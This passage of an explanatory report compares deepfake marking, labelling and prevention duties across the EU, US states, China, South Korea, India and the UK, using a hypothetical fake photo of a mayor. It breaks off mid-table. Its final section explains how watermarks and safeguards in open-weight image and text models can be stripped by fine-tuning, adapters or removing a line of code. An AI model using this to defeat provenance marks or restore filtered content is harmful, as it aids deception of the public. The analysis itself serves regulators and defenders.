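The Act does not impose duties on model makers as such. A developer, fine-tuner or app builder does not publish a picture merely by supplying the means to make it. A user who makes a naked picture of the mayor and keeps it private does not commit the Act's publication offence. The EU ban, however, also covers a professional who only generates such a picture. A user who posts the picture can face prosecution under the Act whether they made it in an app or at home, and whether they are a private person or a consultant. Unlike the EU rules, the Act has no exemption for private persons.

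The picture of the mayor taking a bribe is not intimate, so this Act does not apply to it. The Act also does not cover voice recordings.

### Developers, deployers and tool makers in state law

Texas and Colorado both use the words "developer" and "deployer", but neither state wrote its AI statute mainly for deceptive media. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, defines a developer as a person who develops an AI system that is offered, sold, leased, given or otherwise provided in Texas. A deployer is a person who deploys an AI system for use in Texas. The word "given" covers free releases, if the developer releases a system. An app builder who puts a model into service for Texans could be both developer and deployer, while under EU law the same person would normally be a provider.

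The Texas Act does cover one kind of deceptive media. It prohibits anyone from developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. The word "sole" excludes general image models, since they have many other uses. The ban most clearly applies to undressing websites. An undressing adapter may also have only one purpose, but as in the EU, it is unclear whether an adapter alone counts as a system.

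Colorado's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, defines a deployer as a person doing business in the state who uses a high-risk AI system, meaning one that plays a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending or housing. A developer is a person doing business there who develops an AI system or intentionally and substantially modifies one. A fine-tuner can therefore be a developer, but the Act does not require developers or deployers to mark or label fakes, because making a fake picture is not a decision of that kind. Legislators postponed the Act's start to June 2026 while they argued over rewriting it, so the 2024 wording shows Colorado's approach but may not match its current rules.

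| | "Developer" | "Deployer" | Deceptive media |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Texas** | Develops an AI system provided in the state, even free | Deploys an AI system for use in the state | Only systems made solely for sexual fakes or child abuse material |
| **Colorado (2024 text)** | Develops or substantially modifies an AI system | Uses a high-risk AI system | Not covered as such |

Other state laws target the makers of tools. California's AB 621 (2025) lets people depicted in sexual deepfakes sue anyone who knowingly helps make or spread them. The law presumes a company has this knowledge if it keeps supplying services to an undressing site for more than 30 days after receiving evidence about the site. This puts pressure on the sites' web hosts and payment companies, which are easier to find than the person who trained the model.

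Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 may come closest to covering the person who fine-tuned a model to depict the mayor. Legislators wrote it to protect musicians from voice cloning, but it allows lawsuits against anyone who makes available a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a person's likeness or voice without authorisation. An adapter that only reproduces the mayor's face fits that description well, and the law does not require the tool to be a complete AI system. The general image model does not fit, since its primary purpose is not to depict any particular person. The fine-tuner could respond that the adapter serves political commentary, which the First Amendment protects.

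### Federal pre-emption

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) reported that the Trump administration and leading Republicans wanted a pause on state AI laws in 2025. But in July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.

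An executive order cannot by itself override a state statute. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. California has continued to legislate, enacting SB 1000, AB 2713 and AB 502 within eleven days of one another in September 2026. The state's marking rule would be an obvious candidate for a challenge because it compels companies to disclose information.

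The lawyer Matthew Shapanka writes in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that there are no federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among the states. State rules therefore still apply, and a campaign that works in several states has to check each state's law.

### The four variants in California

The table covers the case in which the mayor is running for re-election, the user posts the bribe picture in California a week before the vote, and courts uphold AB 502.

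| | Private person | Paid campaign consultant |
|---|---|---|
| **Through the app** | The app builder must mark the picture. The user must not knowingly distribute it as real. | The app builder must mark the picture. The consultant must not knowingly distribute it as real, and a campaign advertisement that uses it needs an AI disclosure. |
| **On a home computer** | The user need not mark the picture. The developer probably had to supply marking with the model, as far as feasible. The user must not knowingly distribute the picture as real. | The consultant need not mark the picture. The developer probably had to supply marking with the model, as far as feasible. The rules on distribution and advertisements are the same as for the app. |

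The user's motive matters much less than in the EU. A private person and a consultant face the same ban on distributing the picture, and neither has to mark it. It still matters whether the picture was made with an app or on a home computer, because only a publicly accessible system has a covered provider. Someone who makes a free interface program that includes a model is probably a covered provider, since the Act does not require commercial activity, whereas the EU rules leave this question open for volunteers. The maker of a program without a model is much less likely to be covered, because the program cannot generate anything.

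If a court struck down AB 502, the private person could post the picture without breaking any of these deepfake laws. The mayor could still sue for defamation, but would have to prove that the person knew the picture was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and the case would be unlikely to finish before the vote.

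## How do China, South Korea, India and the United Kingdom divide the duty?

China, South Korea and India put most of the duty on whoever runs a service that generates media. If someone downloads a model and runs it alone, there is no such service, so usually nobody has to mark the output. China still requires that person to declare the fake when posting it, and India does so on the largest platforms. The United Kingdom has no general duty to mark or label AI media, but it is a crime there to create sexual fakes of real adults without their consent, or to make or supply tools for doing so. These crimes apply to individuals as well as companies.

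### China: service providers, technical supporters and users

China has no single AI law. Its regulators write separate rules for each technology, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. Two sets of rules matter most for the mayor's picture. The central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), in force since January 2023, define the parties involved in "deep synthesis", which means using AI to generate or edit text, images, sound or video. The government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025, specify the labels for AI-generated content.

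Under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, a service provider is any organisation or individual who offers a deep synthesis service. A technical supporter provides technical support for such a service, and a user uses the service to make, copy, publish or transmit information. None of these definitions requires commercial activity.

Under China's rules, the app builder in the mayor's case is a service provider. The developer of the underlying model is probably a technical supporter, a term that the Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* uses for those who develop the underlying models and systems. A company can be both, as DeepSeek is when it supplies models to other firms and runs its own chatbot. Anyone who makes the picture in the app is a user, whether a paid consultant or a person with a grudge. "User" is therefore the nearest Chinese term to the EU's "deployer",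 but it has no exception for private persons.

### What a Chinese app builder must do

In China, the service provider must both mark and label content, duties that the EU divides between provider and deployer. The provider must put an implicit label in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with the picture. This label includes the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The Labelling Measures encourage watermarks in the picture itself but do not require them.

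If the service could confuse or mislead the public, the provider must also add an explicit label that people can perceive. A picture needs a conspicuous notice, which must remain when the user downloads the file. For a fake recording of the mayor, the provider could use a spoken notice or a short rhythm. Yu Yonghe, an official at the Cyberspace Administration of China, explains in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* that the rhythm is Morse code for "AI".

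If a user asks for a copy without the visible label, the provider may supply it as long as its service agreement makes clear that the user is then responsible for labelling. The provider must keep the relevant logs for at least six months, and according to OCPL, the metadata must stay in the file. OCPL found that Dreamina, ByteDance's image and video service, watermarks pictures for free users but not for paying users. A consultant could therefore lawfully get an unwatermarked picture of the mayor, but would then have to label it.

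The Chinese rules also require prevention, and not only for sexual material. A service provider must verify users' identities, for instance by phone number, and check what they type and what the service produces. If it finds someone using the service to spread false information, it must act to correct the rumour and report it to the authorities. The app builder would know who asked for the fake of the mayor and the envelope, and would have to check the request. An EU app builder has no such duty for a non-sexual fake.

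Providers and technical supporters that offer face or voice editing must also prompt users to notify the person depicted and get that person's separate consent. This rule may not apply to the mayor's adapter, because an app that draws the mayor from a text request might be generating a face rather than editing one. But the Provisions also require both parties to follow data-protection rules when their training data contains personal information. The Legal 500 reports that the Beijing Internet Court has held that facial information in face-swapping apps is personal information, so an adapter trained on 20 photographs of the mayor would raise the same issue.

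### What Chinese platforms and users must do

Anyone who posts AI-generated content on a Chinese platform must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. Platforms must provide that function and add their own notices in these cases:

- If the file's metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform must tell viewers that it is.
- If there is no such metadata but the user declares the content, the platform must warn that it might be AI-generated.
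- If there is neither metadata nor a declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it must warn that it suspects the content is AI-generated.

OCPL interprets this as requiring platforms to actively detect AI content. Yu writes that the system does not require detection, because many small platforms could not manage it. The text of the Labelling Measures fits Yu's account better. Platforms must check the metadata, but they have to warn about other traces only once they have detected them. A platform that finds nothing in the metadata of the mayor's picture and does not examine the picture further has probably complied.

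App stores must ask whether an app offers generative AI and, if it does, check its labelling materials, so they could stop the mayor's app from reaching the public without labels.

The Chinese law article *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位* (roughly, "Review and Positioning of AIGC Labeling Obligations") criticises the Labelling Measures because the parties' duties overlap and there are no rules on remedies. If a platform put a "suspected AI" notice on a genuine photograph of a mayor taking a bribe, it would help the mayor, and the Measures give the photographer no procedure for removing the notice.

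### A downloaded model under the Chinese rules

The Deep Synthesis Provisions apply to people who use the technology "to provide internet information services". The official Chinese text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), limits this to activity within mainland China's jurisdiction, a condition missing from the common English translation. If Alibaba runs Z-Image on a website for Chinese users, it provides such a service. If it only publishes the weights, it supplies a file but does not generate media for anyone.

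Publishing weights arguably still makes the developer a technical supporter. Technical supporters must review their algorithms regularly, and they must have a security assessment done if they supply tools that can generate or edit faces. That classification makes sense when a Chinese app builder uses the model, because there is a service for the developer to support, but less sense when a person runs the model at home and there is no service. In either case, the developer would not have to mark the pictures, because the Provisions and the Labelling Measures place that duty on service providers.

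China's separate rules on generative AI do not clearly cover a developer who publishes a model for download. According to The Legal 500, they apply to providers who offer generative AI services to the Chinese public, and exclude research and development that the public cannot access. The public can access a published model, so the exclusion does not help its developer, but the developer can still argue that a download is not a service.

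A person running the model at home is not even a "user" under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, because a user is someone who uses a service. They do not have to add metadata. Deleting the developer's watermarking code probably does not break the rule against maliciously removing labels either, since the picture never had a label.

China's Labelling Measures require users of online platforms to declare AI-generated content however they made it. On the better view, a private person with a grudge must therefore declare the mayor's picture when they post it, although the same person would have no labelling duty in the EU. Article 2 could be read as limiting the Measures to labelling by service providers, but that reading would leave Article 10 with almost no effect, since Article 10 addresses users directly and forbids "any organization or individual" to tamper with labels. If the person doesn't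 declare the picture, the platform has no metadata showing that it is AI-generated.

China's labelling rules do not cover every service that people in China can use. OCPL notes that the overseas version of ByteDance's video generator, Seedance 2.0, omits watermarks by default and can be reached from China through a VPN. Users must still declare that a video is AI-generated if they post it on a Chinese platform.

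### South Korea: a duty only for AI businesses

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Shin & Kim's *The AI Basic Act and the Content Industry* (2026), a Korean law firm's newsletter, explains that only "AI business operators" have duties under it. The term covers AI developers, who develop and provide AI systems, and AI-using business operators, who use a developer's AI to offer their own products or services.

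English terms for the Korean categories can mislead. Shin & Kim elsewhere call the counterpart of the AI developer an "AI deployer", but the American law firm Cooley (2026) warns that the Korean categories do not correspond to the EU's provider and deployer. A company that puts someone else's model into its own branded app is an AI-using business operator in Korea and usually a provider in the EU. A consultant who makes a picture with that app is a deployer in the EU but only a user in Korea, with no duties under the Act.

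Shin & Kim's examples of users range from a YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora to a film company that uses an AI service to make an actor look younger. Their work may be commercial, and the public may see only the finished video, but they do not offer AI to anyone.

### How the Korean label works

Under Article 31 of the Act, a business that offers generative AI must tell users so in advance and label what the AI produces. For ordinary output, it can use a machine-readable mark if it also notifies the user at least once. For a deepfake, it must use a notice that people can clearly recognise. The Korean app builder therefore must do what the EU requires of the consultant.

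Under the ministry's guidelines, a notice on the app's screen is enough while output such as the mayor's picture stays in the app. Once the user downloads or shares the picture, the notice must be on the picture itself. A deepfake video needs a notice throughout, such as a logo in the corner, while an audio recording needs only a short statement at the start. Artistic works can have a less intrusive notice.

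The consultant can then crop out the logo. Shin & Kim wrote in March 2026 that there was no legal basis to penalise anyone other than an AI business operator for removing a label during distribution. The lawyer Park Ji-yeon told a policy seminar in November that platforms have no clear duty to preserve the label either, and recommended a separate law on platforms instead of an amendment to the Act (홍, 2026, *AI 생성물 표시, 유통 플랫폼 책임은 공백…"별도 법률로 규율해야*).

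The app builder also faces no immediate penalty, although the duty to label has been in force throughout 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?* reported that the ministry has suspended fines and investigations under the transparency rules for at least a year from the Act's start.

### Open weights under the Korean Act

Under South Korean law, it is unclear whether a developer who publishes only weights has any duties regarding the images the model generates. According to Shin & Kim's newsletter, the transparency duties apply to businesses that ultimately deliver AI products or services to end users, which suggests that they fall on the app builder. But Article 31(2) covers businesses that provide "generative AI" as well as those that provide services using it, and the newsletter lists the developer of age-altering technology among those who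 must comply.

A developer could include marking code in its release, as Black Forest Labs does, even if it argues that it cannot label a picture it never sees. The wording of Article 31(2) gives the ministry some basis for expecting this. The wording on deepfakes is narrower because it concerns a business that provides the output. When a person makes the mayor's picture at home, the developer has provided only the model, so it probably does not have to add a visible notice.

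The ministry's guidelines might not settle the matter, since they are interpretive and not legally binding, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In July, the legislator Ahn Cheol-soo proposed a clearer division, described in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). Developers would add machine-readable marks, and businesses that build services on their models would add notices for people. This would bring Korea closer to California, where a developer who publishes an image generator probably has to supply marking with it. Ahn's bill was one of nine that legislators proposed in about six weeks. The ministry also planned a public hearing in December on reforms to the Act, mainly on whom it should bind.

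Fine-tuning can make someone a developer in Korea if it significantly affects the system's performance, according to the law firm ZwillGen. This test depends on the effect of the change, whereas the European Commission's main indicator for models is the amount of computation. The mayor's adapter probably wouldn't meet the Korean test either, and a hobbyist who uploads it is unlikely to be running an AI business. A firm that retrained a model to imitate politicians and sold access to it would be much more likely to count as a developer.

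A consultant who combines the model and adapter at home offers no AI product or service to anyone, so the Act most likely does not apply. Under EU law, the same consultant must label the picture and probably mark it too.

### Other Korean laws on the mayor's picture

The post may still be illegal even if the AI Basic Act imposes no duty. Article 82-8 of the Public Official Election Act, added in December 2023, bans anyone from making or posting realistic AI-generated media for election campaigning in the last 90 days before a vote. The mayor's picture appears a week before the election, so if its purpose is to make the mayor lose, the ban covers both the consultant and the private person, even if they label it. Before the 90-day period, the Article requires a label on campaign deepfakes.

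Since 7 July 2026, the revised Information and Communications Network Act has also covered "false or manipulated" information. Jung (2026), in *Korea's 'fake news' law is in force*, sets out the regulator's answers to common questions. The mayor could report the picture to a large platform, which may delete it if it breaks the platform's policies. The mayor could also sue the person who posted it for compensation.

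Only large-scale publishers can face enhanced damages. In the regulator's example, a YouTuber qualifies by posting at least three videos in three months, earning income from them, and either having 100,000 subscribers or averaging 100,000 views. A private person with a small account would not face them, and a consultant who posted from a new account might not either.

Korea punishes sexual deepfakes of real people under separate criminal laws. A bill would extend criminal liability to AI-generated sexual content about people who do not exist (Jung, 2026, *Korea moves to criminalize AI-generated sexual content of fictional people*).

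### India: duties for intermediaries

India added AI-generated media to its existing rules for online services, the Information Technology Rules. The government announced the amendments on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later (Bar and Bench). They cover "synthetically generated information", which means audio, pictures or video created or altered by computer so that it appears real, and does not include text alone.

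India places the duties on intermediaries. An intermediary is a person who receives, stores or sends information for someone else, or provides a service related to that information (Freshfields, *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content*). The category traditionally included social networks, web hosts and telecoms companies. According to DSCI's *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026), a summary by an Indian industry body, the amendments extend the duties to intermediaries that offer tools for creating or spreading synthetic media, who must label it prominently and remove it when people misuse it.

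An app that generates the mayor's picture on its own servers is such a tool. Under the amended Rule 3, its builder must take reasonable technical measures to stop users from making certain unlawful content, including media that misrepresents a real person's conduct in a way likely to deceive. A realistic picture of the mayor accepting cash fits that description, so the builder has to try to block it, and a label would not be enough.

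In India, the app builder must add a visible label to lawful synthetic media and, as far as technically feasible, permanent metadata that identifies the tool. The builder must not let users remove either, so the consultant has no lawful way to get an unlabeled copy, whereas China allows one.

Platforms have their own duties. The largest social networks must ask users whether a post is synthetic, take technical steps to verify the answer, and label the post if it is. All intermediaries have three hours to remove unlawful content once someone has properly flagged it, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. A week before an election, the three-hour deadline would help the mayor far more than California's slower licence notices. Intermediaries must also inform their users at least once every three months,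 according to SCC Online (2026), an Indian legal publisher.

### Why an Indian home user falls outside the rules

An intermediary is someone who handles information for somebody else. A person who runs a model on their own computer to make a picture for themselves is not an intermediary, so they do not have to mark or label it. Nor does a paid consultant who makes a picture for a campaign, because making something for a client is quite different from storing or transmitting the client's information, although it could be argued that the consultant makes the picture on the campaign's behalf.

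As the developer, Alibaba can similarly argue that when it publishes Z-Image, it distributes its own file and does not process pictures for the people who later make them. But if Alibaba runs the model for visitors, it offers them a tool in the ordinary sense, and the duties apply.

The app builder might extend this reasoning to claim that it is not an intermediary, because its system creates the picture instead of carrying something the user wrote, but the amendments clearly assume that it is one. The argument also would not help it much. The main sanction for an intermediary that ignores the rules is losing its "safe harbour", the protection that Indian law gives intermediaries against liability for what their users do. An app builder that was not an intermediary would not have that protection.

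The home user must answer the platform's question when posting the picture on one of the largest platforms. If the user answers falsely, the platform has to rely on its technical checks. On a small platform or in a private group, the user may not have to declare anything.

### The United Kingdom: criminal offences for sexual fakes

The United Kingdom has concentrated on intimate images. Since February 2026, it has been an offence to create a "purported intimate image" of another adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Parliament passed the law in 2025, but the government brought it into force only after the Grok scandal, according to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images*.

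These offences cover what a person does, whether or not they run a service. A consultant who makes a naked picture of the mayor commits one, and so does a private person who makes it on a home computer and never shows it to anyone. Someone who pays a stranger online to make the picture can commit the offence of requesting it. The EU ban on sexual deepfakes probably does not cover the private person, and the American TAKE IT DOWN Act covers only publication.

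Since 29 June 2026, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for use as a generator of purported intimate images. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. If a company commits the offence with a director's consent or connivance, the director is guilty too.

In the British offence, a "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form". An adapter is information in electronic form, so prosecutors would not have to show that it forms a complete AI system. The offence covers someone who fine-tunes an undressing adapter as soon as they have made the file, even if they never share or sell it. The EU ban probably does not cover them until they supply a working tool.

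The definition of a generator is wide, since it includes anything that "facilitates" the creation of such images. Read alone, it could cover every capable image model, and perhaps the graphics card. The limit comes from the words "for use as". A person is guilty only if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that they made or supplied the thing for that use. Three files from the mayor's case show how this would work:

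- FLUX.2 [dev] is a general image model, so a reasonable person would not think that its purpose is to make intimate fakes.
- An adapter that removes clothing from photographs has no other obvious use, so its maker is the clearest target.
- An adapter that only reproduces the mayor's face is for making pictures of the mayor. Its uploader could still commit the offence if they advertised it with naked sample pictures, because the circumstances count as well as the file.

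A general model that someone has retrained to produce nudity is a harder case, because it can draw people who do not exist or who have consented, and its maker might say so in the description. The maker can defend themselves by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent its use for intimate images without consent. That is a demanding test for someone who publishes weights. They could train the model to refuse to undress real people, but merely asking users in the description to behave well would hardly be enough.

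The British offence depends first on a system's purpose, whereas the EU provider test involves a detailed examination of its safeguards. Most developers of general models in Britain therefore don't have to prove how good their filters are. But a careless developer whose general model will create nude images of anyone on request may escape the offence if a reasonable person would see the system as an ordinary image generator.

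Internet services that store users' files are separately exempt if they did not know what a file was and promptly remove it once they find out. The UK government describes a further offence that covers possessing or supplying a generator of child sexual abuse images, with a maximum of five years in prison. Possessing a tool for making intimate images of adults is not itself an offence.

### The mayor's bribe picture in Britain

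None of these offences applies to the fake of the mayor with the envelope, and no British statute requires the developer, the app builder or the user to label it as AI-made. That could change for some services. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* says ministers could extend duties under the Online Safety Act, which now apply to search engines and to services where users share content, to providers of "AI services". If a person ran downloaded weights themselves, there would still be no provider for those duties to apply to.

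The mayor's best protection is section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983, which prohibits publishing a false statement of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct in order to affect an election result, unless the publisher had reasonable grounds to believe it. A picture of a bribe that never took place seems to state a fact about the mayor's conduct, although a court would have to accept that a picture can be a statement. The section does not distinguish between private persons and consultants, or between AI output and a forged letter. A court can also order the publisher not to repeat the claim, which may matter more to the mayor than a conviction months later.

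### The six jurisdictions compared

The table shows how each system would treat the bribe picture, except where the only rules on prevention concern sexual material. The American row combines federal law with California's, on the assumption that courts will uphold the state's new ban on election fakes.

| | Nearest word to "deployer" | Who marks | Who labels | Who must prevent | Private user at home |
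|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **European Union** | "Deployer": uses a system under their authority, except privately | The provider of the system | The deployer | Providers and deployers, for sexual fakes only | Need not label. Probably need not mark. |
| **United States** | None for media in general. California's marking duty falls on the "covered provider". | The covered provider | Advertisers, for AI in campaign advertisements. Large platforms must show origin data from January 2027. | Anyone who posts intimate fakes, or election fakes as real. Platforms must remove intimate fakes. | Need not mark. Must not knowingly distribute the picture as real. |
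| **China** | "User": uses a generating service, privately or for work | The service provider | The service provider, the person who posts, and the platform if it finds signs of AI | The service provider, by checking requests and results | Need not mark. Must declare the picture when posting. |
| **South Korea** | "AI-using business operator", usually a provider in EU terms | The AI business, but a mark alone is not enough for deepfakes | The AI business. Fines are suspended. | Anyone, for campaign deepfakes in the last 90 days before a vote | No duty under the AI Basic Act. Must not make or post the picture for campaigning. |
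| **India** | None. The duties fall on the "intermediary". | The intermediary whose tool makes the media | The same intermediary, and the largest platforms | The same intermediary. Platforms must remove flagged unlawful content within three hours. | Need not mark. Must declare the picture on the largest platforms. |
| **United Kingdom** | None | Nobody | Nobody | Anyone, for sexual fakes and the tools made for them | Need not mark or label. May break election law by publishing the picture. |

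## Can marks and safeguards survive once the weights are public?

A developer can train a mark or safeguard into a model's weights before release, so that every copy contains it. But anyone with the weights can train them further, which can weaken the mark or safeguard. Marks and filters in separate code last only as long as people choose to run that code. In the mayor's case, a platform's chance of recognising the picture as AI-made therefore depends on where the mark is and who made the picture.

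### Three places to put a mark

Metadata is information stored in the same file as a picture but apart from its pixels. The program that saves the file can record there that the picture is AI-generated and add a cryptographic signature, so that software can detect later changes. The best-known standard for this is C2PA, which an industry coalition maintains. Metadata is the easiest mark to lose. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) point out in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* that social media services often strip it automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy, so the mayor's picture could lose its metadata without anyone trying to remove it.

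A watermark added after generation slightly changes the pixels in a pattern that a detector can find but people don't notice. It stays in the picture when a platform strips the metadata. However, separate code, rather than the model, adds it. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, noted that disabling a single line of code removed the watermark from the open-source version of Stable Diffusion.

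If the mayor's picture comes from the app, the app builder controls the code that writes metadata and adds watermarks, but a user who runs the model at home controls that code themselves. The model's developer controls neither step after release.

A developer can also train a watermark into the weights, so that the model's pictures contain it whichever program runs the weights. A user can still remove the mark by altering the weights, but a private person who loads ready-made files into a free program probably would not. Rijsbosch and colleagues argue that building in the watermark would change the default, because people who build on a model would have to remove marks instead of adding them.

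### How Stable Signature trains a mark into an image model

Fernandez and colleagues at Meta and the French research institute Inria developed Stable Signature, an early method of this kind. It works on latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion. These models remove noise from a compressed version of the picture, then use a decoder to turn the result into pixels. Stable Signature changes only the decoder.

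The developer first trains two small networks together. One hides a string of zeros and ones in a picture, and the other reads it back. The training process crops, compresses or otherwise damages the picture before the second network reads it, so that network learns to recover the string from damaged pictures. The developer then discards the first network and keeps the second.

Next, the developer picks one fixed string of 48 bits as the model's signature and fine-tunes the decoder until its pictures contain that string. The fine-tuning reduces a combined error:

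L = L_m + 2 × L_i

L_m measures how far the bits the reader finds are from the signature. L_i measures how visibly the picture differs from the one the original decoder would have made. Without L_i, the decoder could learn to carry the signature but produce ugly pictures. This stage uses fewer than 500 pictures and takes 100 rounds, or about a minute on one graphics card.

The developer releases the model with the new decoder, so every picture the model makes should contain the same 48 bits. Adapters like the mayor's normally change the part of the model that removes noise, not the decoder, so pictures made with them should still contain the mark.

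### How many matching bits are enough

A platform that has the watermark reader can extract 48 bits from any picture and compare them with the signature. A picture from another source also gives 48 bits, but each has an even chance of matching, so about 24 will match. The platform needs to set the required number of matches high enough that such pictures almost never reach it.

Suppose that the platform flags pictures with at least 42 matching bits. There are 2⁴⁸ possible strings, all equally likely for an unmarked picture. If C(48, k) is the number of strings that match the signature in exactly k places, the chance of a false alarm is

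[C(48, 42) + C(48, 43) + … + C(48, 48)] ÷ 2⁴⁸ = 14,196,869 ÷ 281,474,976,710,656 ≈ 0.00000005

At this rate, about 5 in 100 million, a platform that checked a billion unmarked pictures a day would wrongly flag about 50 of them. The best detector that Fernandez and colleagues knew of for unmarked AI pictures caught half of them but wrongly flagged about one genuine picture in a hundred, which would be 10 million a day at the same volume.

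The calculation holds only if the bits from unmarked pictures behave like independent coin flips. At first they did not, because the reader favoured some bits and some tended to occur together. Fernandez and colleagues corrected the reader and then tested the assumption experimentally.

Setting the threshold below 48 matching bits allows for damage to the picture. At 44 bits, only one unmarked picture in a billion would pass. With that threshold, the test detected 99% of unaltered pictures from the marked model, 84% of pictures cropped to a tenth of their size, and 65% of pictures that were cropped, brightened and compressed. An ordinary repost of the mayor's picture would therefore often leave enough of the mark to detect.

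Fernandez and colleagues also showed how to trace a picture to a customer by giving each customer's copy of the model its own signature. Among 100,000 customers, they could identify the right one for 98% of unaltered pictures. Everyone who downloads a public model gets the same file, so a match would show which model produced the mayor's picture but not who used the model.

### Newer watermarks for open-weight models

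Researchers have since moved the mark to other parts of the model. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) describes one successor that trains the decoder to carry users' identities and another that trains the noise-removing network instead. *Cert-LAS* (2026) marks an older Stable Diffusion model for a different purpose, to let the owner prove that the model is theirs. The paper's sample pictures show that people can still adapt the marked model with a LoRA and two similar techniques. A mark therefore need not spoil a model for fine-tuners, although good pictures after fine-tuning are not evidence that the mark is still there.

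Some of the clearest figures on durability concern text. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same problem as Stable Signature. A company that runs its own language model can mark text by slightly favouring certain words as the model writes. Someone who runs downloaded weights controls the software that chooses the words and can leave that step out, so the preference has to be in the weights.

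Earlier methods trained a model to imitate a marked version of itself, but the model learned the pattern imperfectly while the detector still looked for the original pattern. Xue and colleagues train the model and the pattern together, so the detector looks for what the model has learned. They also estimate which changes to the weights would erase the mark, and train the model to withstand them. On several open models, their detector recognised 92% of marked texts while wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked ones.

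Further training weakened the mark. The table gives the share of marked texts that the detector still detected when it wrongly flagged 5% of unmarked ones.

| Further training | Xue and colleagues' method | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| 300 steps | 70% | 48% |
| 1,500 steps | 37% | 23% |

If 100 of the 1,000 texts a platform checks come from the altered model, the detector, at its 37% detection rate, would flag 37 of them and wrongly flag 45 of the other 900. Most of its warnings would be false, so the platform could hardly use them to justify labeling someone's post.

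These figures do not apply directly to images, which have far more room for a hidden pattern than a short text. But image marks built into the weights face the same basic risk, because further training changes those weights. Such marks are therefore much more useful for catching people who use a model unmodified than people who try to evade detection.

Watermarks that are not built into a model's weights are stronger when a company runs the model. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that Anthropic marks all text from the Claude models it has released since 2 August 2026 and gives users no way to opt out. Anthropic's method is based on Google's SynthID-Text, and both favour certain words as the model writes. Someone running an open-weight model could skip that step.

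Nemecek and colleagues' main complaint is that outsiders cannot check companies' claims about marks on hosted models, so the researchers had to test SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. In prose, the mark affected quality no more than changing the random seed did. In code, where a model has fewer acceptable choices at each step, their detector did little better than guessing. Open weights make this kind of independent test possible, but they also make it easier to find out how to defeat a mark.

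### Safeguards against harmful output

An app's filters do not apply to someone who runs the model at home, so the only safeguards left are those the developer put in the weights.

Developers can filter the training data, for example by removing sexual pictures before training begins, as Black Forest Labs did. A model trained without such pictures has little to draw on when a user asks for one, and there is no refusal for the user to get around. The developer has to do this before release, since adding a filter later means training again on the cleaned data. Other people can still supply what the developer left out. A small adapter can teach the base model the mayor's face even if the original training data didn't include it. An adapter can restore filtered material in a similar way, although the fine-tuner must collect the pictures and the results may be worse than those of a model trained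 on them from the start.

A developer can also try to remove a concept, such as nudity or a named celebrity, from a finished model by training it until requests for that concept produce something else. This costs much less than training a new model. But neural networks do not store each concept separately, so removing nudity can also spoil harmless pictures of swimmers or medical subjects. If the developer removes too little, much of the concept may remain in the model, and restoring it through further training can be easier than teaching it from scratch. The method also works poorly for local politicians, because no developer can list every mayor in advance, and an adapter trained on a mayor's face would bring it back anyway.

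Tamper-resistance training is meant to make safeguards last longer. The developer repeatedly simulates an attempt to fine-tune the model towards harmful output, then adjusts the weights so that the attempt makes less progress. Xue and colleagues used a related idea to defend their watermark. This slowed the loss of the mark considerably but did not stop it, and safeguards may fare similarly. Developers can simulate only some of the ways in which people might alter a model. A model that resisted all further training would also be useless to the many people who fine-tune models on a drawing style or a company's products.

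Safeguards in open weights can still prevent misuse. Misusing an image tool often takes no training. In the report that Stan covered, plain prompts were enough on most of the leading Hugging Face tools. A safeguard that only a skilled person could remove would have stopped those requests, unless someone had already published an adapter that undid it. The EU ban on sexual deepfakes requires reasonable and adequate safeguards, so a provider could not easily defend leaving them out by arguing that experts can get past them.

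None of the three approaches would do much to prevent the picture of the mayor taking a bribe, because a developer cannot remove people, envelopes and cash from a model without ruining it. The mark matters far more here.

### What fifty image generators did

In 2025, before the EU's marking duty applied, Rijsbosch and colleagues tested how often image generators marked their pictures. They chose 50 widely used systems from Google and App Store search results and from the most popular image tools on Hugging Face. They made at least two pictures with each system, one of a PhD student and one deepfake of Donald Trump at McDonald's, or of a flood in Maastricht if the system refused. They examined the files' metadata, ran the public detectors they could find, and read the systems' documentation and any available code.

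The study sorted the systems by how the provider had obtained its model. The table counts a system as marked even if only some of its pictures carried the mark, and as labelled even if users could remove the label.

| Kind of provider | Systems | Machine-readable mark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
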